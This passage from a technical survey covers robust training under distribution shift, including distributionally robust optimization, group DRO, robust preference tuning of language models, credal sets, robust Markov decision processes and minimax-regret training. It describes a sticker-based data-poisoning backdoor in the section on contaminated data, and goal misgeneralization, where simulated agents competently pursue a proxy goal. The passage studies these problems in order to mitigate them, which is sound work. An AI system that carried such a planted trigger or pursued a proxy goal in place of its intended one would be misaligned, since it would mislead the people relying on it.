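With a likelihood cutoff of 0.1, an alarm leaves only the two new-scanner hypotheses in the set, while two images without an alarm leave only the other two. The detector provides information about the scanner but not about whether the mark can be trusted, so in either case one of the remaining hypotheses puts the correlation at 30%, and a maxmin system chooses the stable feature.

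Designers can learn more from changes in the inputs if they assume a particular kind of shift. Some methods use unlabelled deployment inputs to predict how much a model's accuracy will fall. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of these methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. The methods worked on some shifts, such as artificial image corruptions, but not on all of the complex shifts found in practice.

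An alarm is still useful if the system can hand the case to a doctor, whose diagnosis provides a label. A single diagnosis showing that the correlation failed is 14 times as likely if the correlation holds 30% of the time as if it holds 95% of the time, because the chance of failure is 70% rather than 5%.

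## Benchmark experiments on robust training and set-valued prediction

Even a reliable detector can leave several shift hypotheses plausible, so designers also try to build systems that work acceptably under all of them. Robust training fits a single model to the worst distribution in a set. Set-valued prediction instead keeps the ambiguity in the model's output for a decision rule or a person to handle.

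### The sets used in robust training

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) picks the model h that minimizes

max over Q in U of L_Q(h),

where L_Q(h) is the expected loss of h under Q and U is a set of distributions. The choice of U determines which shifts the model is prepared for.

| Set U | Members | Shifts it contains | Shifts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative-entropy ball | distributions within relative entropy ρ of the training data | changes in how common familiar cases are | cases absent from the training data |
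| Wasserstein ball | distributions reached by moving training examples a small average distance | small changes to many inputs, or large changes to a few | large changes to many inputs |
| Group mixtures | all mixtures of known groups | changes in the groups' proportions | new groups, and changes within a group |
| Huber contamination | (1 − ε)P + εR, for any distribution R | any change that affects at most a fraction ε of cases | changes that affect more cases |

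The radius ρ is hard to justify. Suppose the correlation in the cue example held in 90% of training cases. A system trained against a relative-entropy ball stops using the cue only if the ball reaches p = 5/9, which requires a radius of about 0.39. Sampling error in 100 cases would justify a radius of only about 0.023, and that ball contains no p below 0.83. A designer who sets the radius by sample size therefore gets protection against sampling error but very little against a shift.

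A related set contains every reweighting that gives no training case more than 1/τ times its original weight. The worst expected loss over this set is the average loss on the worst fraction τ of cases, which financial analysts call conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). With τ = 0.05, the set includes every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of the training data, and nobody has to name the subgroups in advance.

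A Wasserstein ball can include inputs that never occurred in training. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one into the other, so moving every image by 0.05 counts the same as moving 5% of the images by 1. But distances between images don't always match differences in meaning. Measured in pixels, a faint change of brightness across a whole image can be as large as the removal of a small lesion. Venkatesh and colleagues object that the worst case in a ball is often noise that no real process would produce, and that training against it makes the model less accurate.

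With group mixtures, the system's choice depends on how the designer defines the groups. If the groups are three hospitals where the correlation holds in 80%, 90% and 95% of cases, the worst mixture has p = 0.8. The cue earns 8 there and the stable feature earns 5.8, so the system relies on the cue. If the designer instead splits the same training data into cases where the correlation holds and cases where it fails, the mixtures include every p from 0 to 1. The system then chooses the stable feature, which earns at least 5.

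### Contaminated and poisoned data

The statistician Peter Huber's contamination model allows an unknown fraction ε of the data to come from anywhere, including from an attacker. If this happens in deployment, the worst expected loss is

(1 − ε)L_P(h) + εM(h),

where M(h) is the highest loss that h can suffer on any case. When loss is the error rate, M(h) is 1 for every model that is wrong about at least one possible case. The formula then ranks models exactly as plain training does, whatever ε is. Contamination changes the choice only when some models can lose more than others. In the cue example with p = 0.9, the worst payoff is 0 for the cue and 5 for the stable feature, and the system switches when ε exceeds about 0.38.

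If the training data are contaminated, they come from (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the clean distribution the designer is targeting and R is the contaminating one. The possible clean distributions are the reweightings of the data that give no case more than 1/(1 − ε) times its original weight. A maxmin designer would minimize the worst loss over these distributions, which amounts to treating the easiest cases as contamination and discarding them.

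Planted errors are often the hardest cases, however, because they contradict the rest of the data. Suppose 90 correctly labelled training cases have a loss of 0.2 each and 10 mislabelled ones have a loss of 3. The mislabelled cases account for about 63% of the average loss over all cases, but 94% of the average loss over the worst fifth, so training to minimize the latter mainly fits the errors. In 2021 Runtian Zhai and colleagues traced much of DRO's poor and unstable performance to such outliers, and proposed discarding some of the highest-loss cases before reweighting the rest. This can also discard rare kinds of patient, because their loss can be as high as that of a labelling error.

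Some attacks produce no high-loss examples. An attacker might add a small sticker to 1% of the training images and label all of them healthy. The model learns that the sticker means healthy, so its loss on those images is low. The dangerous case, an ill patient with a sticker, never occurs in training, so reweighting the training data cannot introduce it. The designer has to control where the data come from or test the model on images with the sticker added.

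### Group DRO

Group DRO, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a neural network to minimize its loss on the worst mixture of known groups. That mixture always consists of a single group, but switching abruptly between groups makes training unstable. The algorithm therefore gives each group a weight and adjusts the weights gradually.

1. It calculates each group's average loss on the current examples.
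2. It multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It changes the network's parameters to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose the scanner's mark agrees with the diagnosis in group A and contradicts it in group B. The groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.4, and η is 0.5. The multipliers are e^0.1 and e^0.7, so the new weights are about 0.35 and 0.65. One parameter controls how much the network relies on the mark, and raising it reduces A's loss at a rate of 0.3 and increases B's at a rate of 0.6. The weighted loss then rises at a rate of 0.35 × (−0.3) + 0.65 × 0.6, or about 0.28, so the update reduces the reliance on the mark. If 95% of the training cases belong to A, the average loss used in plain training changes at a rate of 0.95 × (−0.3) + 0.05 × 0.6, or about −0.26, so plain training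 increases the reliance on the mark.

This works only while the groups have different losses. A large network can memorize its whole training set, which brings the loss in every group close to zero and leaves no differences for the weights to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found this on a set of celebrity portraits, where the worst group's test accuracy was 41.1% with both plain training and group DRO. When they added a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents memorization, group DRO reached 86.7%, while plain training fell slightly to 37.8%. The gain therefore came from combining group DRO with the penalty. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

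Later comparisons were less favourable to group DRO. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared plain training with group DRO and other methods on several collections of images from different domains. When they tuned plain training as carefully as its competitors, it did about as well as the best of them. In 2022 Badr Youbi Idrissi and colleagues came close to group DRO's worst-group accuracy just by balancing the groups in the training data.

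Singh and colleagues compared these methods on coloured handwritten digits. The task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour also predicts the class, but the probability e that a red digit belongs to the higher class varies between environments. The ten training environments over-represent one direction of the correlation.

| Method | Accuracy at e = 0 | Accuracy at e = 0.5 | Accuracy at e = 1 |
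|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 72.0% | 69.7% | 67.7% |
| Plain training within that environment | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Group DRO gained about 47 percentage points over plain training at e = 1 and lost 42 at e = 0. Its accuracy also fell well short of the 73.5% that Singh and colleagues give for an ideal classifier that relies only on shape. Since its accuracy rises with e, the model was still using colour, but in the way that suited the rarer environments, which is a form of over-caution. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for a predictor that is optimal in every training environment at once, had a better worst case than group DRO, even though only group DRO explicitly optimizes the worst case.

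### Robust preference tuning for language models

Developers use the same sets when they tune language models on human preferences. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a person marks the better of two responses, and training raises the probability of that response relative to the other. The loss on a pair is −log s, where s is the probability of the person's choice under the model's current preferences.

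People in other places, or asking other kinds of question, may prefer different responses. In 2025, Zaiyan Xu and colleagues developed two versions of DPO, one for a Wasserstein ball around the preference data and one for a relative-entropy ball. Both improved on ordinary DPO when test preferences differed from training preferences. Debmalya Mandal and colleagues (2025) studied shifts in the prompts. On average, their robust training made reward models more accurate on two unfamiliar datasets, with the clearest gains on reasoning. Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied the idea of group DRO to groups of people, which improved results for the groups that the model had served worst.

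A relative-entropy ball gives each pair a weight that grows exponentially with its loss, as in the formula for the multiplier rule. Suppose s is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three pairs. With θ = 1 the weights are proportional to 1/s, so the last pair gets 76% of the total. That pair may represent people whose preferences the model has neglected, or its label may be a mistake. Outliers are hard to avoid in preference data because reasonable people disagree about many pairs and there is often no correct label to check against.

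### Building the set from environments and labellers

Venkatesh and colleagues avoid a radius by using all mixtures of their listed worlds, each of which pairs an input distribution with a labelling mechanism. The worst expected loss occurs at a corner of this set, which is one of the worlds, so the problem reduces to

min over h of max over worlds (i, j) of L_ij(h).

This is group DRO with each world as a group. To keep training from jumping between worlds, they suggest minimizing τ log Σ e^(L_ij/τ) instead, where τ is a smoothing parameter unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR. With two worlds whose losses are 0.2 and 1.4, the harder one gets 92% of the weight at τ = 0.5 and 56% at τ = 5.

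When the input distribution is fixed and only the labelling is in doubt, the designer can measure the size of the set. If the labellers are consistent, the set's diameter is the highest rate at which any two of them disagree. With ten labellers, about 375 examples are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, without knowing the right answers. If the labels are noisy, the observed disagreement is an upper limit on the diameter. For example, two labellers who each make independent errors 10% of the time disagree 18% of the time.

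Venkatesh and colleagues also prove that disagreement between labellers puts a lower bound on the error. Suppose two labellers disagree on 40% of inputs, and the learner sees labels from one of them but may be judged by the other. Any answer on a disputed input is wrong according to one labeller, so even the best strategy has an excess error of at least 20 percentage points in the worst case. Collecting more labels from the same labeller doesn't lower this bound.

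The experiments check the geometry on synthetic data. Combining 20 bell-shaped input distributions with 10 labellers gave 200 worlds and 40,000 pairs. The distances between worlds stayed within the predicted limits. When both the inputs and the labeller changed, the upper limit exceeded the true distance by 0.165 on average for labellers who gave probabilities and by 0.096 for those who gave definite labels. These results support the theory but don't show that a model trained this way is more accurate after a real distribution shift.

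Venkatesh and colleagues call the method free of hyperparameters because the set has no radius to tune. The designer still chooses the lists, and one bad entry can dominate them. Suppose two expert labellers agree and a third labels at random between two classes. Every model disagrees with the third in half of cases, so the worst-case error is 50% for any model with a lower error on the experts' labels. The objective is then the same for an excellent model and a mediocre one. If the third labeller is instead the only specialist who notices a rare finding, training for the labeller the model fits worst protects a minority view that is correct. The disagreement rate does not show which of these situations applies.

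### Leaving the degree of caution to the user

The engineer who trains a model often doesn't know how cautious its user will want to be. Singh and colleagues therefore train a single model that takes a caution level λ as an extra input. At λ = 0, training minimizes the average loss over the training domains, and at λ = 1 it minimizes the loss in the worst domain. For values in between, it minimizes the average loss over roughly the worst 1 − λ fraction of domains. For three hospitals with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the objective is 0.3 at λ = 0, 0.4 at λ = 1/3 and 0.6 at λ = 1.

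A doctor sets the caution level λ when using the model, so the model has to work at every level. Training it on levels drawn from any particular distribution would amount to guessing which levels the doctor will choose. The algorithm, imprecise risk optimization, is instead designed to find updates that improve the model at every level. At each step it computes the distribution over λ for which the average gradient is shortest, then moves the model's parameters against that gradient.

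Suppose the losses at two caution levels have gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The shortest weighted average of these gradients is (0.2, 0.6), with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. A small step against this average reduces both losses at the same rate, because its dot product with each gradient is 0.4. A small step against the equally weighted average, (0.5, 0.5), would reduce only the first loss. When the shortest average is zero, no small change can improve every level at once, and the algorithm stops.

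Singh and colleagues measured each model's regret, its excess loss compared with a model trained for a given value of λ, and took the largest regret over all values of λ. One test used 250 synthetic training domains and 250 test domains in which an input either raised or lowered the outcome. Another used one year's data to predict hourly bicycle rentals in the four seasons of the next year.

| Training | Largest regret, synthetic | Largest regret, bicycles |
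|---|---|---|
| Average case only | 6.18 | 4.81 |
| Worst case only | 2.01 | 0.66 |
| Imprecise risk optimization | 0.87 | 0.42 |

A simpler alternative, which also takes λ as an input but draws it uniformly in training, did almost as well in some tests, so much of the gain over the average-case model comes from letting the user choose λ. However, its largest regret was 0.94 in a separate synthetic comparison, against 0.56 for the new method, and 0.72 on the bicycle data. At high caution levels on the bicycle data, the new method did better than models trained for those levels. Singh and colleagues attribute this to worst-case objectives discarding data from easier domains, which a model that covers all levels can still learn from.

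On the coloured digits, the method's accuracies were 95.8%, 69.5% and 70.3% at e = 0, 0.5 and 1. It fell at most 29.7 percentage points short of models trained within each environment, compared with 45.9 for group DRO and 71.7 for plain training. But Singh and colleagues used a low λ in the first environment and a high one in the others, while each standard method had a single setting. Getting these accuracies therefore requires knowing roughly which environment applies. A user who doesn't know this and sets λ high everywhere gets results close to those of invariant risk minimization.

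Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to state their own level of caution, and that training for every level takes more computation. The training data also limits how cautious the model can be. If the correlation held in at least 80% of cases at every training hospital, then even λ = 1 does not prepare the model for a hospital where it holds less often.

### Imprecise Bayesian networks

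A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over its parameters and updates it on the training data, so its predictions average over many possible networks. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single prior with a set of priors.

1. The designer chooses several priors over the parameters and, if the noise in the data is also in doubt, several likelihoods.
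2. A computer approximates the posterior for each pairing of a prior with a likelihood.
3. For a new input, each posterior gives a distribution over outputs, and the credal set contains all mixtures of these distributions.
4. For each distribution, the system finds the smallest region of outputs with a probability of at least 1 − α. It returns the union of these regions.

Every distribution in the credal set assigns the union a probability of at least 1 − α. The true distribution does too if it belongs to the set, but the procedure does not guarantee that it belongs.

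Caprio and colleagues tested this on simulated racing cars. The model uses a car's recent positions to predict a region for each of its next positions. In the shifted test, the training cars followed the left, right and centre lines of the track, while the test cars took the fastest line, which curves more. The baseline averages the same kind of networks into one distribution.

| Test, with regions meant to cover 90% | Averaged ensemble | Credal set |
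|---|---|---|
| Single positions, no shift | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| Whole predicted path, no shift | 63.8% | 91.4% |
| Single positions, new racing line | 91.9% | 97.9% |

The large improvement for whole paths is useful because a planner needs the entire path to stay inside the predicted region. For single positions, the averaged ensemble already covered more than 90% even on the new line, and the credal set overshot the target further. A union of regions is at least as large as any one of them, and coverage doesn't penalize size. A region containing the whole track would cover every position but be useless for overtaking.

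In another test, a simulated artificial pancreas used the predictions to choose insulin doses. The training data contained no meals, but the simulated patients ate during the test. Caprio and colleagues report that the wider credal intervals led to safer control than the averaged ensemble. They measured safety by the time blood glucose spent below 70 or above 300 mg/dl. The desired range ends at 180, so this measure doesn't count the harm when a cautious controller leaves a patient at 250.

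### What the width of a credal set measures

Caprio and colleagues also tried to separate epistemic uncertainty from randomness in the outcome. They estimated the randomness as the lowest entropy among the networks' predictions, where entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. They reported the highest entropy minus the lowest as the epistemic uncertainty.

Caprio and colleagues tested the measures on corrupted photographs. As Gaussian noise grew from low to high severity, the epistemic measure rose from 0.145 to 0.176 and the randomness measure from 0.066 to 0.102. The baseline's estimate of randomness fell slightly, which they regard as an error. On handwritten digits, however, the epistemic measure fell from 0.189 to 0.142 as rotation increased, while the randomness measure rose from 0.072 to 0.196. A strongly rotated digit is unlike the networks' training data but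 usually not ambiguous, so the measures wrongly count much of the uncertainty as randomness.

This can happen because, when every network becomes unsure, the lowest entropy rises towards the highest and the difference shrinks. The difference can also be zero when networks disagree almost completely. For example, if one network gives a class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, both predictions have an entropy of about 0.06. The full credal set also contains their equal mixture, which has an entropy of 0.69, but the reported figure leaves mixtures out and so is only a lower bound.

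The four priors in the image tests also differed only in the random seed that initialized them, so the set represents variation between training runs. None of the priors corresponds to a particular hypothesis about deployment.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* shows how badly sets of this kind can fail. Its own predictor uses a relative-likelihood cutoff to widen the set when few training examples resemble the input. This predictor and six others were trained on images of blood cells, then tested on recognizing other medical images as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

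| Unfamiliar images | Relative likelihood near the input | Best of the other credal predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.906 | 0.780 |
| Skin | 0.962 | 0.788 |
| Retina | 0.995 | 0.337 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.983 | 0.095 |

An AUROC of 0.095 means the predictor was usually more certain about breast scans than about blood cells. Members of an ensemble trained on the same data can agree confidently about an input that none of them has a basis for judging. On everyday photographs the advantage was much smaller, with AUROCs of 0.929 and 0.912 on the hardest set of unfamiliar images.

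The successful predictor used a cutoff of α = 0.95. By the usual large-sample approximation, an interval for a single probability at this cutoff contains the true value only about 25% of the time, and 95% coverage would require a cutoff of about 0.15. So a set can rank inputs well by familiarity even if it is too narrow to contain the right distribution.

### From a credal set to a decision

The same paper combines its credal sets with a rule that attends only to large losses. For an input x with credal set C_x, the system chooses the prediction p that minimizes

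max over q in C_x of E_q[max(ℓ(p, Y) − v, 0)],

where ℓ is the loss and v a threshold below which losses don't count. The designer finds v on held-out data by minimizing the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases.

The threshold v moves predictions towards the middle. Suppose the true probabilities of two classes are 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is −log of the probability given to the class that occurs, and v is 0.5. Once the system gives the first class a probability of 0.61, the loss for that class is below 0.5 and no longer counts, so the system gives the remaining 0.39 to the second class. This happens even with a single known distribution, and a credal set adds another adjustment for ignorance.

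The researchers tested the rule on tissue images with increasing corruption. Its tail losses were equal to or lower than those of the other methods at every severity, and its advantage grew as the corruption increased. Its average loss was slightly higher than theirs on clean images and lower on badly corrupted ones. When the researchers set α to 1, which leaves a single distribution, losses grew faster with corruption, so the set itself contributed to the result.

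The experiments also lowered α. As α approaches 0, the set grows to include every distribution, and the system predicts equal probabilities for all classes, whatever the image. With nine classes, that prediction always has a loss of log 9, or about 2.2, while a confident mistake that gives the true class a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. The uninformative prediction therefore does well on the worst cases but poorly on average, so a benchmark that reported only tail losses would reward a system whose predictions ignore the image.

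### A triage experiment

A simulated triage task assigns losses to the system's decisions. Each patient is healthy, has flu, or has sepsis, and the system chooses one of three actions.

| True condition | Send home | Treat for flu | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Flu | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Sepsis | 20 | 14 | 2 |

Suppose a patient either is healthy or has sepsis, and the probability of sepsis is s. A system that minimizes expected cost sends the patient home if s is below about 0.31. With a threshold of v = 4, sending the patient home counts as 16s and intensive care as 4(1 − s), so the system switches to intensive care at s = 0.2. If the credal set contains every s from 0 to some upper limit, the system switches when that limit passes 0.25. It can then send a patient who probably has no sepsis to intensive care because it was trained on too few similar patients.

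With α = 0.95, this happens only when there is almost no evidence. If none of the similar training patients had sepsis, the upper limit is 1 − 0.95^(1/e), where e is the total similarity weight of the training examples. This limit exceeds 0.25 only if e is below about 0.18, which is less than a fifth of the weight of one closely matching example. The narrow sets would give poor coverage here, but they keep the system from admitting everyone.

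About 3% of the simulated patients were septic with unusual symptoms. A representative training set of 4,000 patients would include about 120 of them, but this one included only about six, and most training patients with similar symptoms were healthy. Compared with a standard network that minimizes expected cost, the credal system reduced the average cost in the tail from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97.

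When the researchers applied the same rule to the network's single estimate, or to an ensemble's credal sets, the system sent nearly every patient to intensive care. The average cost was about three times as high, close to the 5.8 for admitting everyone. Some of the successful predictor's advantage may come from better probability estimates rather than from its sets, because it estimates probabilities from similar training cases instead of the network's usual output.

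The researchers also compared the credal system with a network trained on the worst fraction of its losses, which is DRO with the reweighting set. That network avoided the catastrophic decisions as long as the training data contained any of the unusual septic patients. With none, it failed like the standard network because there were no such patients to reweight. The credal system's tail cost stayed between 6.4 and 6.9 whether the training data contained all 120 of these patients or none. With 30 of them, the standard network's tail cost fell to 7.4, and the ensemble using the credal system's decision rule had a slightly lower tail cost than the credal system (6.36 versus 6.49).

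## Experiments with agents in simulated environments

Unlike a classifier's prediction for one patient, an agent's action can change the situations it faces later, so a mistake can reduce later payoffs as well as the immediate one. Researchers have tested cautious agents mainly in small simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true dynamics and can often calculate the best possible result.

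### Robust Markov decision processes

The model of states, actions and discounted rewards used in inverse reinforcement learning is called a Markov decision process. A robust Markov decision process replaces its transition probabilities P(s′|s, a) with a set U of possible ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the equation for the best worst-case value of each state:

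v(s) = max over π of min over P in U of Σ π(a|s)P(s′|s, a)[r(s, a, s′) + βv(s′)],

summed over actions a and next states s′, where π is the policy and β the discount factor. This robust Bellman equation gives the value of the best policy if U is closed, convex and rectangular, which here means that the worst probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another. To solve it, a computer starts with any values and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by β or less.

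Suppose the cue system is either in use or suspended. If it relies on the cue and the correlation fails, the clinic suspends it for the next case, during which it earns nothing, and then puts it back in use. The set contains every p from 0.6 to 0.9, and β is 0.9. The table starts with all values at zero and gives the worst-case value of each choice.

| Pass | Rely on the cue | Rely on the stable feature | Value in use | Value suspended |
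|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.24 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 13.88 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| limit | 54.38 | 56 | 56 | 50.4 |

In the second pass, for example, the cue is worth 0.6 × (10 + 0.9 × 6) + 0.4 × 0 = 9.24. A maxmin agent picks the cue when it considers a single case, but picks the stable feature when it also considers the suspension. An agent with a single prior becomes more cautious too, relying on the cue only if p is above about 0.72, instead of 0.56. At p = 0.9 it would still rely on the cue.

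Making the set of possible worlds convex can remove the benefit of learning. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent keeps returning to a crossroads where one action always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but it doesn't know which is which. If it chooses at random on the first visit and uses what it learns from then on, it guarantees an expected return of 4.29 with a discount factor of β = 0.9. Without using its history, it can guarantee only 2.37. If the designer adds all mixtures of the transition probabilities, the set also contains a world where each action leads to the good state half the time. No policy has an expected return above 2.37 in that world, so learning no longer raises the guarantee. Mixing the two original worlds as hypotheses would not cause this problem, because a single random draw before the first visit would settle which action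 is correct on every visit.

The shape of the set also affects how pessimistic the calculation is. In an experiment from *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), a policy optimized for the estimated probabilities had a worst-case return of 31.51 over a rectangular set and 35.63 over a set that linked the probabilities in different states. Optimizing for the rectangular set raised the worst-case return over that set to 38.69, but may have lowered returns under other members of the set. Rectangular sets are hard to avoid, however, because even calculating one fixed policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard for general sets.

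### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal that led to nearly the same behaviour in training as the intended goal. For example, a simulated mouse that trains in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner may learn to run to that corner. If the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still finds its way to the corner but ignores the cheese.

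*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls each configuration of the environment a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true return more than C below the maximum. Distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training levels and a larger fraction q of deployment levels.

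Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected return over the training levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is 0.001. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on 99.9% of levels and at most 1 on the others, so its expected return is within 0.001 of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that whenever α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best training return pursues the proxy in deployment and falls short there by more than qC. This policy's training return is too close to the best to rule it out, but the theorem doesn't establish that training will find it.

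Their alternative is to minimize the largest expected regret over all distributions of levels. They prove that if a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum, its return is within ε of the best possible under every distribution of levels, including the deployment distribution. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has expected regret of at most ε under every distribution. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal in advance, but must be able to train the agent on levels where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior, and reward it correctly there.

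The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see which level it is in. Suppose the cue example has two levels that the agent can't tell apart, one where the correlation holds and one where it fails. Relying on the cue with probability 4/9 gives an expected regret of about 2.22 in both levels, which is the lowest possible worst case. If the correlation holds in 90% of deployment cases, this policy earns 7.28 on average, while always relying on the cue earns 9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound for hidden levels allows exactly this shortfall of 1.72, which is the lowest worst-case regret (2.22) minus the lowest regret possible in deployment (0.5). Minimax regret therefore helps most when the agent can recognize a rare situation but has had little incentive to learn how to handle it, and helps less with ambiguity the agent can't resolve.

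### Training on high-regret levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three simulated mazes, each on a 13 × 13 grid.

| Environment | Non-distinguishing levels | Deployment levels | Share of distinguishing levels needed by standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
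| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | about 10% |

In the third environment, the mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. When keys are plentiful, a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

The standard method, domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed training distribution. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. When the share was lower than those in the table, the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels but badly on distinguishing ones, where they scored highly on the proxy. This pattern indicates that the agents had learned the wrong goal, rather than that they were less skilled in general.

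Two other methods choose training levels by their estimated regret. Robust prioritized level replay stores the highest-regret levels it has found and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

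Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. The other, called an oracle, calculates the best return exactly with a shortest-path algorithm, which is possible only because the mazes are simple.

In the corner maze, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, every combination of method and estimator produced agents that generalized correctly, while domain randomization still failed. ACCEL with the oracle succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to 0.001%. These methods work because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so they replay those levels far more often than the generator produces them.

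In the two cheese environments, a training run with the regret-based methods took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization, because estimating regret requires playing additional levels. In the dish environment, extending domain randomization beyond 200 million steps gradually eliminated misgeneralization at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring it to the level that most of the regret-based methods reached in 200 million.

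### Where the regret-based methods failed

Except for ACCEL with the oracle, the methods misgeneralized when distinguishing levels were too rare. A method that stores levels can't replay one it has never found, and edits that preserve a level's type can't turn other levels into distinguishing ones. When ACCEL could move the cheese at random, its edits created distinguishing levels, so it prevented misgeneralization even when the original generator produced none. The designer of a real system would need a simulator that can produce the relevant change, such as images from a scanner that the hospital doesn't yet own.

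ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in the keys-and-chests environment when it estimated the best possible return from the agent's experience. With only three chests, the agent rarely gets a high return by chance. If it has never opened more than one of them, the estimated best return is the return for opening one chest. ACCEL then estimates a regret of about zero, even though the agent could have opened two more chests, and concentrates on other levels.

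When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents with good average scores found it in most positions but failed in a few. The results depend on how easily the network can learn the proxy. The researchers had encoded the dish's position six times in the mouse's observations and the cheese's position once. With a single copy of each, agents trained with domain randomization were much less likely to misgeneralize. The thresholds in the table are therefore specific to these environments, and a designer can't use them to work out how many unusual cases another system needs.

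### Worst-case value as a training objective

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents on the levels with the lowest returns, which corresponds to maximizing worst-case value. These agents failed even on ordinary levels. In the corner maze, walls sometimes cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no policy can earn a reward. About 18% of ordinary levels were unsolvable, but under most training distributions unsolvable levels made up about 80% of the stored levels. The agent learned almost nothing from them because nothing it did earned a reward. A regret-based method discards such levels because their best possible return is zero, which makes their regret zero.

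The difficulty would remain even with perfect optimization. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, where only the second pays a reward. In the first state, one action leads to the second state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action reaches the reward, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero. Maxmin therefore ranks the actions equally, although the second action is better for every other value of ξ. At ξ = 0.25 and a discount factor of 0.9, the second action yields a return of 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the first.

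Abate and colleagues propose choosing, from the policies with the best worst-case return, one that no other policy beats under what is in effect Bewley's unanimity rule. Their algorithm adds little computation to the usual method for robust Markov decision processes. However, their approach only breaks exact ties in worst-case return. If doing nothing earned 0.01 in every world, and trying to reach the reward earned 0 in the worst world and 4.5 in another, a maxmin agent would still do nothing.

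Worst-case regret avoids this kind of inaction because it counts the 4.5 that the agent gives up. But it requires an estimate of the best achievable return, and the keys-and-chests results show how a poor estimate can mislead training. Worst-case value needs only the current policy's return, which is much easier to measure. It is a reasonable objective when some action gives an acceptable result in every world, as relying on the stable feature does in the cue example.

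### The infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that maximizes worst-case value and uses the infra-Bayesian update. As a check, they first gave it a single probability distribution, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four bandit problems. Differences in the later experiments therefore come from how the agents represent uncertainty rather than from differences in their code.

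In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. The chance of getting a 1 can change before every pull, but stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one combination of endpoints from the two ranges, and some of these picked the first arm. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second arm, because it would expect an average reward of 0.6 from that arm and 0.5 from the first. The experiment therefore shows that a bad prior can lead to a bad choice, but a set of priors isn't necessary to avoid it.

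The infra-Bayesian agent would keep choosing the second arm even if the first gave higher rewards for thousands of rounds. This is sensible if an opponent can change the odds at any time, but wasteful if the odds are stable.

In a second experiment, the agent can learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is the 0.7 arm, but not to whether the world is risky. The greedy Bayesian agents in the table choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

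| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
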